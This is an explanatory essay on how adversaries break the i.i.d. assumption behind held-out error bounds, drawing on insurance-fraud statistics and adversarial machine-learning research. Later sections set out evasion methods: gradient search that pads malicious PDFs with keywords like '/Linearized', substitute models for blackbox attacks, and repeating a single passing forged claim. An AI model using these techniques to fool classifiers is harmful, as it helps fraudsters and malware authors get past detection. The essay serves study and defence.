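# Why the i.i.d. assumption fails when users can supply fabricated inputs

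## The i.i.d. assumption and what it guarantees

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program has selected because it predicts past examples well. Banks use such models to score credit applications, antivirus companies use them to tell harmful programs from harmless ones, and insurers use them to decide which claims to examine more closely. Before using a model, its developers normally estimate how often it will be wrong by running it on examples not used in its training and counting the mistakes. This estimate is reliable for future cases only if the test examples and the future cases are all independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same probability distribution and none affects another.

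The i.i.d. assumption is a fair approximation for much of what people try to predict. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the weather and the outcomes of medical treatments as cases where the future is uncertain but nobody is working against the forecaster. He contrasts these with spam filtering, where spammers change their messages to get past the filter. The same problem arises wherever people supply the evidence used to judge them. For example, a claimant can forge an invoice, and a credit applicant can invent an employer.

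### Two distributions and an example

Write P for the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q for the distribution of the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. An example is a pair (x, y). Here x is the input, say the form, photographs and invoices of one insurance claim, and y is the truth about it, genuine or fabricated. A model h takes x and returns a guess h(x). Its true error is the probability of a wrong guess on a fresh example from P:

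err(h, P) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

Nobody can observe this number, because nobody can examine every claim that P might produce. Developers can compute the held-out error, which is the share of mistakes on a sample S of n examples from P that they kept out of training:

err(h, S) = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / n

The insurer cares about err(h, Q), the error rate in use. If Q equals P, the held-out error is a good estimate of it.

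Suppose an insurer tests its model on 10,000 held-out claims, which investigators have correctly identified as 9,500 genuine and 500 fabricated. The model passes 40 of the fabricated claims and flags 60 of the genuine ones, so its error is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Its miss rate, the share of fabricated claims it passes, is 40 in 500, or 8%. Its false alarm rate, the share of genuine claims it flags, is 60 in 9,500, or 0.63%. The 1% error is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of claim is (0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.63%). It makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because a rule that passed every claim would have an error of only 5%.

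### Hoeffding's inequality

A different 10,000 claims would have given a slightly different figure. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such an average can stray. Score each claim 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average score is then the held-out error, its expected value is the true error, and for any margin ε

Pr[ |err(h, S) − err(h, P)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

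Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of being misled, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For the insurer, δ is 0.05 and n is 10,000, so ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. With 95% confidence, then, the true error is within 1.36 points of the measured 1%, which puts it below 2.36%. The miss rate was measured on only 500 claims, so its margin is 6.1 points, and the share of fraud that gets through could be anything from about 2% to 14%.

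The proof uses independence and identical distribution at different steps. To bound the chance of a large deviation, it multiplies the sum of the deviations by a constant, exponentiates the result, and applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean. This leaves the expected value of a product with one factor for each claim. If the claims are independent, that equals the product of the expected values, each of which is easy to bound. Seldin stresses that this step fails without independence, and that for some dependent data the average never converges to the true value. For example, if the 10,000 test claims were copies of a single claim, the held-out error would be either 0 or 100%, however many copies the insurer made.

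Hoeffding's inequality relates the held-out error to the mean error over the distribution that supplied the test claims. The result predicts error on future claims only if they come from that same distribution. *Quantitative probing* (2022) assigns independence to training and identical distribution to testing, which slightly oversimplifies, since Hoeffding's bound concerns testing and needs both.

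The bound is popular because its only condition is that the test set be an i.i.d. sample from the distribution on which the model will be used. As *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out, the bound holds for any model, any learning algorithm and any training set, so a developer can apply it to a model that nobody understands. Whether the condition is met depends on how people collected the data, and the test itself cannot confirm it.

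Developers can also invalidate the guarantee themselves by using test scores to choose a model, because the chosen model is then no longer independent of the test data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces warnings about this problem back to a 1973 textbook. If the models were finished before testing, a wider margin can account for the selection. Suppose the insurer tests 50 finished models on the same 10,000 claims and keeps the best. Adding the probabilities of a misleading score across all 50 models replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(100/δ), which increases the margin from 1.36 to 1.95 points.

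### VC dimension and the standard learning bound

Training also selects a rule, usually from infinitely many candidates, and adding up chances one rule at a time doesn't work for an infinite set. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different labellings that the candidates can produce on a finite sample, since the sample can distinguish two rules only if they label some example in it differently.

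A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every possible assignment of the two labels to those points, some rule in the class produces it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3; linear rules on k features have dimension k + 1. Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings grows no faster than n^d + 1, far slower than the 2^n that are conceivable. The standard bound follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the class satisfies

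err(h, P) ≤ err(h, S) + √( 8 ln( 2((2n)^d + 1) / δ ) / n )

where S is now the training sample. For a linear rule on ten features of a claim, d is 11. With 10,000 training claims and 95% confidence the last term comes to 30 percentage points, and with a million claims to 3.6. Figures like these explain why developers of large models lean on held-out tests. The theoretical interest of the bound is that a finite d guarantees learning from enough i.i.d. data, whatever P happens to be. If d is infinite, Seldin shows, then for every sample size there is some problem on which the largest gap between true and training error averages at least 25 points.

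The proof uses a second sample of n examples, the "ghost sample", also drawn from P and independent of the first. If some rule looks much better on S than it really is, the gap will probably show up on the ghost sample, because the rule's error there will be close to its true error. The ghost sample can stand in for future data because both are assumed to come from the same distribution. The next step is to pool all 2n examples and split them at random into two halves. This leaves the probabilities unchanged only because the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so each could as easily have landed in the other half. For any one labelling, a random split rarely produces halves with very different error rates, and there are few enough labellings that the total probability of such a split for any of them is small. If the second half instead consists of claims that people wrote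 after studying the model, swapping examples between the halves can change the probabilities, so the proof no longer applies.

### Three ways to breach the assumption

The joint probability of an input and its truth factors as Pr(x, y) = Pr(x) · Pr(y | x), and either factor can change.

When only Pr(x) changes, the model sees a different mix of inputs, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, after a hailstorm the insurer receives thousands of claims for dented roofs. A dented-roof claim with given details is as likely to be honest as before, but the model was trained on very few such claims and may judge them badly.

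The relationship between inputs and labels, Pr(y | x), can also change. Suppose invoices from a certain chain of garages almost always accompanied honest claims until forgers obtained the template. A claim with the same invoice is now more likely to be fraudulent, and training on more of the old data would only make the model more confident in the wrong prediction.

The remaining violation occurs when examples depend on the model's earlier outputs. Seldin describes a model that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, they make it false. At the insurer, a claimant whose claim the model rejects may alter the invoice and resubmit it, so the second claim exists only because the model rejected the first.

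Fabrication tends to produce all of these together. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models an adversary who changes what malicious inputs look like, but not how many there are, and leaves innocent inputs unchanged. This changes the overall distribution of inputs. By Bayes' rule, it also raises the probability that an innocent-looking input is malicious, wherever the disguised ones now fall. The new inputs also depend on the classifier's behaviour, because the adversary chooses the disguise to suit the classifier.

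### Accidental and deliberate shift

Distribution shift often occurs without anyone causing it deliberately. A hospital may buy a new camera that produces darker images, or a new disease may cause symptoms that no patient in the training data had. The resulting errors can be serious, but neither change depends on where the model is weak, so it may affect inputs that the model handles well or badly. Once the distribution stops changing, developers can label a fresh sample from Q, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to Q as it did to P.

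Deliberate shift moves inputs towards the model's errors. Let E be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. The insurer's test shows that E has a probability of about 1% under P. It does not limit the probability of E under Q, and a person who wants a fabricated claim paid has a strong incentive to find the part of E where such claims pass and reuse it. Fresh samples also help less, because Q now depends on h, so adversaries can change their claims again if the insurer retrains. For this reason, Dalvi and colleagues held that methods for tracking gradual drift would not be enough, since they let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier.

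Their experiment shows how large the effect can be. They trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. On unaltered messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages and flagged 2 legitimate ones, an error of 3.3%. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message, starting with the words most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed all 481 spam messages, and its error rose by 13.4 points to 16.7%. The Hoeffding margin for a held-out test of that size would be 2.5 points. An adversary-aware version of the filter missed only 93 spam messages, but it was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy.

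The insurer's test included 500 fabricated claims, so P does include fraud, but those claims came from people who had never faced this model, and the 8% miss rate describes only such claims. Deliberate shift still need not reach all of E, because an adversary can alter an input only so far before it stops serving its purpose. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells anything, and a forged claim must likewise still ask for money. How much of E the shift reaches depends on what adversaries lose by altering their inputs and on what they can find out about the model, and the held-out test measures neither.

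### What makes a decision high-stakes

How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. A decision is high-stakes when a single error can do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Error rates don't reflect this because they count every mistake equally. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, the house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade for nothing costs 2,000, so missing a fire is 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

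Hoeffding's inequality also works for costs instead of counts, but the margin then grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees the average cost per decision only to within about 41,000 kroner, roughly twenty times the price of a call-out. So even with i.i.d. data, a good average is weak evidence about rare and expensive errors. Some errors are also harder to reverse than others. An insurer that wrongly flags an honest claim can apologise and pay a week later, but it usually can't recover money sent to an invented person.

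### Early history

Researchers first confronted the problem in spam filtering. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a spam message to get it through. Later that year, Dalvi and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically as a game between classifier and adversary. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers do not know the classifier perfectly, and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used network intrusion detection as their main example and called the assumption at risk "stationarity", meaning that future data follow the distribution of the training data. They distinguished attacks that tamper with training from attacks that probe a finished model. They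 also classified attacks by whether the attacker needs one particular input to pass or any input will do, and by whether the aim is to slip through or to cause so many errors that the operators switch the system off. They noted that a system that keeps learning in use can tolerate slow changes in the data, but also gives an adversary the chance to steer what it learns.

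## What users can fabricate, and evidence that they do

How much damage adversaries can do depends partly on what they are free to submit. A spammer's message has to carry an advertisement, but a thief with a stolen phone only has to get it to unlock. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies adversaries by these limits. Gilmer and colleagues criticised a large body of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, because most of it considered only small changes to existing images. They count an input as adversarial if an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like.

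### Five sets of options

Under the strictest limit in their classification, indistinguishable change, the adversary receives an input drawn at random from P and may alter it only in ways no person could notice. In the laboratory, researchers have made accurate image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing pixels this slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that somebody would attack under this limit and found no convincing case. Subtlety often helps an adversary, for instance by delaying discovery, but an adversary who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one or start from a different input.

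A content-preserving change also starts from a given input, but the alteration can be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing have to evade software that looks for copies of the broadcast, so they crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers don't mind, because they only want to watch the fight. Some pirates have also hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos.

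An adversary limited to non-suspicious inputs can submit anything that a person would take for real. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a site that has face-recognition cameras and security guards. The banned people can wear any disguise that looks to the guards like an ordinary uncovered face. Fraudsters faced the same kind of constraint in 2026, when they copied the closed website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand that had gone into administration in January. In June, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. The copies had to get past the chatbot and then look like a real shop to the customer.

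A content-constrained input must carry particular content or have a particular effect, but it need not look real to anyone. Spam is the oldest example. Some spammers avoid the filter by putting the advertisement in an image they draw from scratch. Malware authors can likewise write any program that runs and does the intended damage.

Finally, an unconstrained input can be anything. A thief trying to open a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can hold up any object that unlocks it, because nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues cite hackers who demonstrated such an attack on the iPhone X. The thief still has to build a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate matter from what the object must look like.

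Which case an attack belongs to can depend on who is watching. Without the guards, the banned group could hold anything in front of the camera, so their inputs would be unconstrained. A claims handler normally reviews insurance claims, so an invented claim has to be non-suspicious. If an insurer pays small claims automatically, an invented claim only has to get past the model.

### Why an invented claim has no original

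Research on small changes starts with an example (x, y) from P and lets the adversary add a perturbation δ to the input, up to a maximum size ε. The usual measure of a model's weakness is its robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer:

robust error = Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the total change in an image's pixels. Such measures match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change.

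A fraudster who invents a car crash has no honest claim x to start from, so the limit ε on distance from x does not constrain the forged claim. The fraudster chooses from the set C of all claims that ask for money and that a handler would believe. The fraud works if h passes just one claim in C that the fraudster can find and produce.

Robust error is also an average over random starting points, and fraudsters don't start at random. Suppose that for 10% of fabricated claims, some small change would get the claim past the insurer's model. A fraudster who had to start from a random fabricated claim would fail 90% of the time, but one who could choose would start from a claim in the vulnerable 10%.

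Sometimes an original does exist, but the insurer never sees it. Welingelichte Kringen's *Bijna 10.000 keer verzekeringsfraude ontdekt*, a Dutch news article, describes a policyholder who claimed for a stained carpet and sent a photograph as proof. Analysis showed that the stain had been added with an AI tool, and the insurer rejected the claim. The photograph only had to look real, so how much it differed from the clean original did not matter. Gilmer and colleagues argue similarly that a disguised person's undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it first.

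Another reason exaggeration doesn't fit the formula is that it changes the correct label. A driver with £2,000 of real damage who claims £3,500 has made a modest change to an honest claim, but the change makes it fraudulent. The formula keeps the original label y, "genuine", so it would count the model as correct for approving the inflated claim.

### Goal, knowledge, attempts and order of moves

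Adversaries also differ in which errors they need the model to make. A person on the banned list needs the camera to misidentify them as anyone else, while a person trying to pass as an approved visitor needs it to misidentify them as someone on the approved list. The second task is usually harder because fewer errors would achieve it. The distinction disappears when the model has only two possible outputs, as in the insurer's case, where the fraudster needs the output "genuine".

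Some attackers can achieve their goals without making the model err. Researchers have often justified work on small perturbations with the example of stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Insurance fraud can also bypass a model that only examines claims, because people can lower their premiums by giving false answers when they apply for a policy. In the Dutch figures, 69% of detected fraud took place at the application stage.

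An attacker's knowledge ranges from complete access to the model and its training data, which researchers call the whitebox setting, to the blackbox setting, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer worked in the whitebox setting, and Lowd and Meek's attackers worked in a setting closer to blackbox. Attackers can also learn about the process around the model, and knowing which insurance claims an investigator will read can help a fraudster more than knowing the model's parameters. *Zurich warns fraudsters are getting better at exploiting 'weak' spots* (McGee, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from Scott Clayton, head of claims fraud at the insurer Zurich's UK business, that fraudsters increasingly understand how insurers handle claims.

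The number of attempts matters most in the blackbox setting, where each output reveals a little about the model. A malware author with a copy of a scanner can test a file thousands of times in private, while a claimant waits days for each decision and has to give a name and bank account details with each claim.

Whether the i.i.d. assumption can be restored depends on who moves first. If adversaries settle on a method before the defender builds a model, and the method does not depend on that model, their inputs have a fixed distribution that the defender can sample, as after any accidental shift. If the defender moves first, adversaries can adapt their inputs to the finished model. Gilmer and colleagues think confusion over this point explains a run of failed defences. Several research groups built detectors for the output of known attacks, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these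 detectors with attacks designed against them. In most businesses the two sides take turns, as spammers and the developers of spam filters do.

### Fabrication in insurance claims

Insurers regularly publish fraud figures, but nearly all of them cover only the fraud insurers caught. British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers (ABI) figures reported in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. The number of cases fell 2.7% from 2024, while their value rose 14%. Neither change shows whether people committed more fraud, because both also depend on how hard insurers looked.

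The ABI has estimated that undetected fraud is similar in value to detected fraud, according to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is ‘committed to tackling fraud’*. This is a rough estimate, since undetected fraud can't be counted directly. If it is right, insurers miss about half of all fraud by value. The hypothetical insurer's model missed 8% in its held-out test, but a real insurer can include only known frauds in such a test.

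Zurich and Quantexa, a data-analysis company whose software Zurich uses, found that organised criminals had used generative AI to make supporting evidence for one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (November 2026). TechRadar gave no sample size, and did not explain how the analysts recognised AI-made evidence or whether they examined every fake claim. Zurich's overall fraud totals are more reliable. It found 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million from September 2025 to the end of September 2026, according to Insurance Age's *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (2026). Injury and other liability claims made up £61.6 million of this, motor claims £28.1 million and property claims £19.6 million. If the one-in-five rate applied to all 4,359 claims, about 870 would have included AI-made evidence.

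Even a careful count of that kind would cover only the fabricated claims that insurers detect. Suppose that 1,000 fabricated claims reach an insurer and that 400 of them contain AI-made evidence. If the insurer catches 100 of those 400 and 400 of the other 600, AI-made evidence appears in 100 of the 500 detected claims, or 20%, although the true share is 40%. If AI-made evidence were easier to catch than other kinds, the count would overstate its share instead.

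Better detection also makes it harder to compare years. Zurich found 4,049 fraudulent claims worth £94.79 million in 2024, so its latest count is about 8% higher and the value 15% higher. In between, it adopted Quantexa's system, which Zurich (2025) described as linking each claim to records from other insurers and company registers. Some of the increase may therefore be fraudulent claims that Zurich would previously have paid. The 20% in the title of Insurance Post's *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (2026) is the rise in detected fraud and is separate from the one-in-five figure for claims involving AI.

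Figures from Aviva, another large British insurer, have caused similar confusion. Aviva (2026) announced that it had uncovered more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, and that fraudsters were increasingly using AI-generated images and documents. It did not give a number for the AI cases in that summary. *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written summary in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nevertheless attributed the entire sum to fake scenes and documents made with AI, although much of it came from ordinary exaggeration.

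Surveys give larger numbers but weaker evidence. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and that 36% of consumers would consider altering a claim image or document. Verisk, which sells fraud-detection technology to insurers, commissioned the surveys of 300 American claims professionals and 1,000 consumers. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how common such documents are. If only one claim in 1,000 contained one, someone who had checked 5,000 claims and noticed every alteration would still have a 99% chance of having seen at least one. The 36% figure is weak evidence of actual fraud, because people who would consider altering an image or document may never submit an altered one.

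In an older survey of 200 claims handlers, 94% suspected that people had used AI to manipulate at least 5% of claims, and 19% thought the share might be as high as a quarter, according to InsurTech Insights' *UK Insurance Fraud Surges as AI Tools Aid in Falsifying Claims*. These are guesses, because handlers see many claims but rarely learn which of the convincing ones were false. The handlers also observed that AI-made documents turn up mostly in claims under £2,000. This would make sense if fraudsters know that small claims receive less scrutiny, but it could also mean that people who commit small frauds are more careless.

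Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud. RUSI quoted this figure without a count, so it could mean a rise from 10 reports to 47 or from 10,000 to 47,000. Part of the increase may come from victims and officials becoming quicker to suspect AI.

### Identity checks, malware and medical evidence

The figures on identity checks are less well documented than those on insurance. *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* (Recamara) reports a 58% annual rise in the use of deepfakes, meaning AI-made faces or voices, in attempts to defeat biometric checks. It also reports a 40% rise in injection attacks, where the attacker feeds prepared video into the software in place of the camera's picture. It gives no clear source for either figure and no starting numbers. The iPhone X attack is firmer evidence, but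 it shows only that somebody could defeat one product, not how often thieves manage it.

Criminals are known to earn money from malware that passes the scanner, and they control every byte of the file. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. A company may use such a detector to catch known malware from unsophisticated authors, or to send files to the right human analyst. An error then does less harm than it would if the detector were the only barrier.

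Fabricated medical evidence appears mainly in insurance fraud, usually as a false story with paperwork to support it. Aviva found exaggerated medical claims among its travel policies, with documents that failed checks. The claims handlers in the older survey listed medical reports among the documents they believed people were faking. Insurance Times reported that about half of the casualty fraud detected at the insurer Ecclesiastical involved slips and trips, and many of those claims relied on false accounts of an injury.

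The table compares these settings by what limits the adversary and who pays when a fabricated input succeeds.

| Domain | What people fabricate | Constraint | Cost of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Losses, photographs, invoices, injuries | Non-suspicious: a claims handler must believe it | The payout; detected frauds in 2025 averaged £14,300, LBC reported |
| Online shops found through chatbots | Copies of a real shop's website | Non-suspicious: shoppers must trust it | The shopper's money |
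| Site entry with guards | A disguise | Non-suspicious: an ordinary uncovered face | A banned person inside |
| Face unlock on a stolen phone | A mask or image | Unconstrained: nobody is watching | Access to the owner's data and accounts |
| Malware scanning | Program files | Content-constrained: the program must still do its damage | An infected computer or network |
| Spam filtering | Text and images | Content-constrained: the advertisement must survive | Usually a few seconds of the reader's time |
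| Copyright detection | Altered copies of a broadcast | Content-preserving: viewers must still enjoy it | Lost subscription fees |

### Real attacks are mostly crude

Most of the documented fabrications, including exaggerated losses and staged crashes, needed no knowledge of machine learning. Exaggerated loss was the most common type of detected fraud in the ABI's 2025 figures, with 26,900 cases. Staged or contrived incidents rose by 30% to about 5,600. Recamara reported that fraudsters targeting Aviva were moving from staged collisions to inflated bills for repairs, hire cars and injuries, but Allianz UK reported a surge in staged crashes during the same year (Recamara, 2026, *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*).

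Detected insurance fraud is a biased sample of all insurance fraud, since crude fraud is presumably easier to catch. A claimant who had found a subtle weakness in the model would be paid and would never appear in the ABI's figures. Spam and pirated video provide better evidence because their successes are visible. A spam message that gets past the filter reaches its recipient, and an illegal stream is useless unless people can find it. Gilmer and colleagues could therefore examine attacks that had reached their audience, which involved cropping, re-filming and home-made images. They found no sign that attackers in these settings needed invisible changes to the pixels.

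Generative AI has made crude methods more effective. In *The new face of insurance fraud?*, staff at SAS, an analytics company that sells fraud-detection software, describe asking an AI tool for pictures of a van that had crashed into a tree. They then asked for a closer view, which removed even more of the surroundings that an investigator might check. This vendor demonstration is not evidence of how often claimants do the same, but it shows that someone with little skill can forge such a picture with a sentence of instructions and no information about the insurer's model. The picture may still fall in a region of inputs that the model has never seen.

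## How users turn rare errors into frequent ones

A held-out test measures how common errors are under P, but an adversary needs only one input that the model gets wrong, because anyone who finds such an input can submit it again or pass it on to others. How often the error occurs in use then depends little on how rare it was under P.

### Finding one error and repeating it

The insurer's model had a miss rate of 8%. Suppose fraudsters now submit fabricated claims of the same kinds as those in the test, choosing each one independently of the others. Each claim fails with probability 0.92, so k claims all fail with probability 0.92^k. For any miss rate m,

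Pr[at least one of k tries succeeds] = 1 − (1 − m)^k

At a miss rate of 8%, the fraudsters have a better than even chance of success within 9 tries and a 95% chance within 36. The test only narrowed the miss rate to between about 2% and 14%. For the same 95% chance, they would need 149 tries at 2% and 20 at 14%.

Suppose fraudsters then learn which fabricated claim passed, and all 500 fabricated claims among the next 10,000 copy it with new names, dates and bank details. If the model treats the copies like the original, it passes all 500 instead of 40. It still flags 60 genuine claims by mistake, so errors rise from 100 to 560, and the error rate from 1% to 5.6%. Paying every claim unexamined would give a lower error rate, 5%. The model, the genuine claims and the share of fraud are all the same as before.

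Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tried this attack on models that read handwritten letters. They used 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters to train a neural network with a held-out error of 1.3% and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with an error of 3.6%. Their simulated adversary could see a model's answers but not its workings. For each letter, it took the first image that the model misread from a reserve of 3,000 and made 3,000 near-copies, each with the brightness of a single pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. The researchers then mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary images. If the neural network misreads every copy, its error on the mixture is about 51%, from only eight original mistakes. At an error rate of 1.3%, the adversary has to try about 77 images on average to find each mistake.

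Some adversaries can cause errors without altering any inputs. They submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". Every defence the researchers surveyed was vulnerable to this, because each made some errors on its test set. The researchers also tried a crude alteration, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, on a digit-reading model that its developers had trained to withstand small changes. About half the time, this produced an error within six tries.

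The insurer's figure of 36 depends on the tries being independent. Thirty-six claims with the same forged invoice may all fail if the model detects the template, while a fraudster who learns something from each rejection may need far fewer. Thirty-six people who shared their results might avoid the attention that one person filing 36 claims in one name would attract. Copying is also risky, because 500 similar claims look suspicious side by side even if each looks ordinary alone. A model that judges one claim at a time can't detect the resemblance, so the method of Goldwasser and colleagues compares the whole batch of new inputs with the training data and can then abstain.

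### Why a perfect test score does not help

Suppose the insurer improves its model until it catches all 500 fabricated claims in the test. The true miss rate may still be above zero. A model with a true miss rate m catches n fabricated claims in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

For 500 claims the limit is 0.6%, much tighter than the 6.1-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to cover every possible error rate.

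However, (1 − m)^n is also the probability that an adversary fails n times in a row. If the true miss rate is at the upper limit, that probability is 5%, so an adversary with n tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing a model on n fabricated claims is the same experiment as attacking it with n fabricated claims. After a test on 500 claims with no misses, the miss rate could therefore still be high enough that an adversary with 500 tries would very probably succeed. The true rate may be much lower, and the adversary may well fail, but the insurer cannot tell from the test.

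A larger test can give some assurance if the insurer can limit the number of tries. To keep an adversary's chance of success in k tries below 5%, the miss rate has to be below about 0.051/k. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence requires a test with about 58 times k fabricated claims and no misses. That is about 2,100 claims for 36 tries. If a malware author can run 10,000 files past a private copy of a scanner, the equivalent test needs about 584,000 malicious files. These figures assume that the adversary's inputs come from the same distribution as the fabricated inputs in the test, but a test of any size can fail to cover a new kind of forgery.

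### Bounds that survive a change of distribution

Part of the guarantee does carry over from P to Q if the two distributions are close. If E is again the set of examples that the model gets wrong, its error is P(E) under P and Q(E) under Q. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Since E is one of the sets that the definition covers,

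err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + TV(P, Q)

Goldwasser and colleagues give a more intuitive proof of the inequality. One can sample from Q by drawing an example from P and then, with probability TV(P, Q), replacing it with something else. The result can be an error only if the original was an error or was replaced, so the bound adds the probabilities of these two events. Their proof concerns the set of inputs that a model declines to classify, but the same argument works for any set.

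Another bound uses ratios. If no example is more than L times as probable under Q as under P, then adding up the probabilities of all the examples in E gives

err(h, Q) = Σ Q(x, y) ≤ Σ L · P(x, y) = L · err(h, P)

This bound can be useful after an accidental shift such as the hailstorm. If roof claims become three times as common and other claims become rarer, L is 3, so an insurer whose true error rate was 1% before the storm knows that the rate will not exceed 3% afterward.

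Fraudsters can make both bounds useless without inventing anything new. Suppose the model's true miss rate on fabricated claims is 8%, and fraudsters stop submitting the claims it catches but keep submitting those it misses, in the same proportions as before. Each remaining claim becomes 1/0.08 = 12.5 times as common among fabricated claims, so the ratio bound is 12.5 × 8% = 100%. Since 92% of the probability has moved, the total variation bound is 8% + 92% = 100%. The actual miss rate is also 100%, so nobody can tighten either bound without assuming more about Q.

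Copying a single claim makes Q even more concentrated. If that claim accounted for one in a million fabricated claims under P, L is now a million and the total variation distance is 0.999999. The total variation bound is tighter for all 10,000 claims together, because only the fabricated 5% have changed. It limits the overall error to 1% + 5% = 6%, compared with an actual error of 5.6%. But every fabricated claim could get through without the error exceeding 6%, so the bound doesn't assure the insurer that any fraud will be caught.

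The insurer can't calculate L or the total variation distance in advance, because adversaries choose Q after seeing what the model accepts. Afterwards, the insurer can use the ratio argument to decide which examples to check. Among examples that are at most L times as common as they used to be, errors have a total probability of at most L · err(h, P). Any error probability above that must come from examples that have become more than L times as common.

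### Guided search

If a model missed only one fabricated input in a million, an adversary trying inputs at random would need about three million tries for a 95% chance of success. Adversaries can succeed with far fewer tries if they can tell which changes bring an input closer to acceptance. Most classifiers calculate a numerical score and compare it with a threshold, so changes in the score can guide the search even while the classification stays the same.

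*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) showed how to do this with malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords in a file's structure and flagged the file if the resulting score was too high. With full access to a classifier, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each keyword count increases. The attack changes the counts by a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the file is now too different from the original, the attack moves it back to the permitted distance. It then recalculates the gradient and repeats the process until the score stops falling.

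Biggio and colleagues allowed the attack only to add keywords, because removing material could break the file. They set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files. The linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, nearly always passed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. The first keyword was usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files.

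Attackers who can see the score but not the model can try each possible change in turn and keep the best. With 100 keywords, one round could take 100 queries, whereas calculating the gradient once gives the same information. Attackers who see only "accept" or "reject" can train a substitute, a model of their own that imitates the target. Biggio and colleagues' simulated attacker collected 100 files, recorded the target's answer for each, trained a substitute on those answers and ran the gradient search on the substitute. The resulting files got past the real classifier almost as often as files made with full access. Training on the files' true labels instead of the target's answers worked about as well, so an attacker with a labelled collection might not need to query the target. An attacker can also reuse one substitute for any number of malicious files.

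The neural networks in this experiment at first seemed much harder to fool, largely because the search was weak. Their scores were almost flat far from the threshold, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues changed the search to favor files that resembled known legitimate ones, it succeeded much more often. The experiment used only 1,000 files and a simple way of describing them. The researchers altered keyword counts instead of building and running new malware, but they argue that the necessary keywords are easy to add to a real file.

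In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used guided search to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

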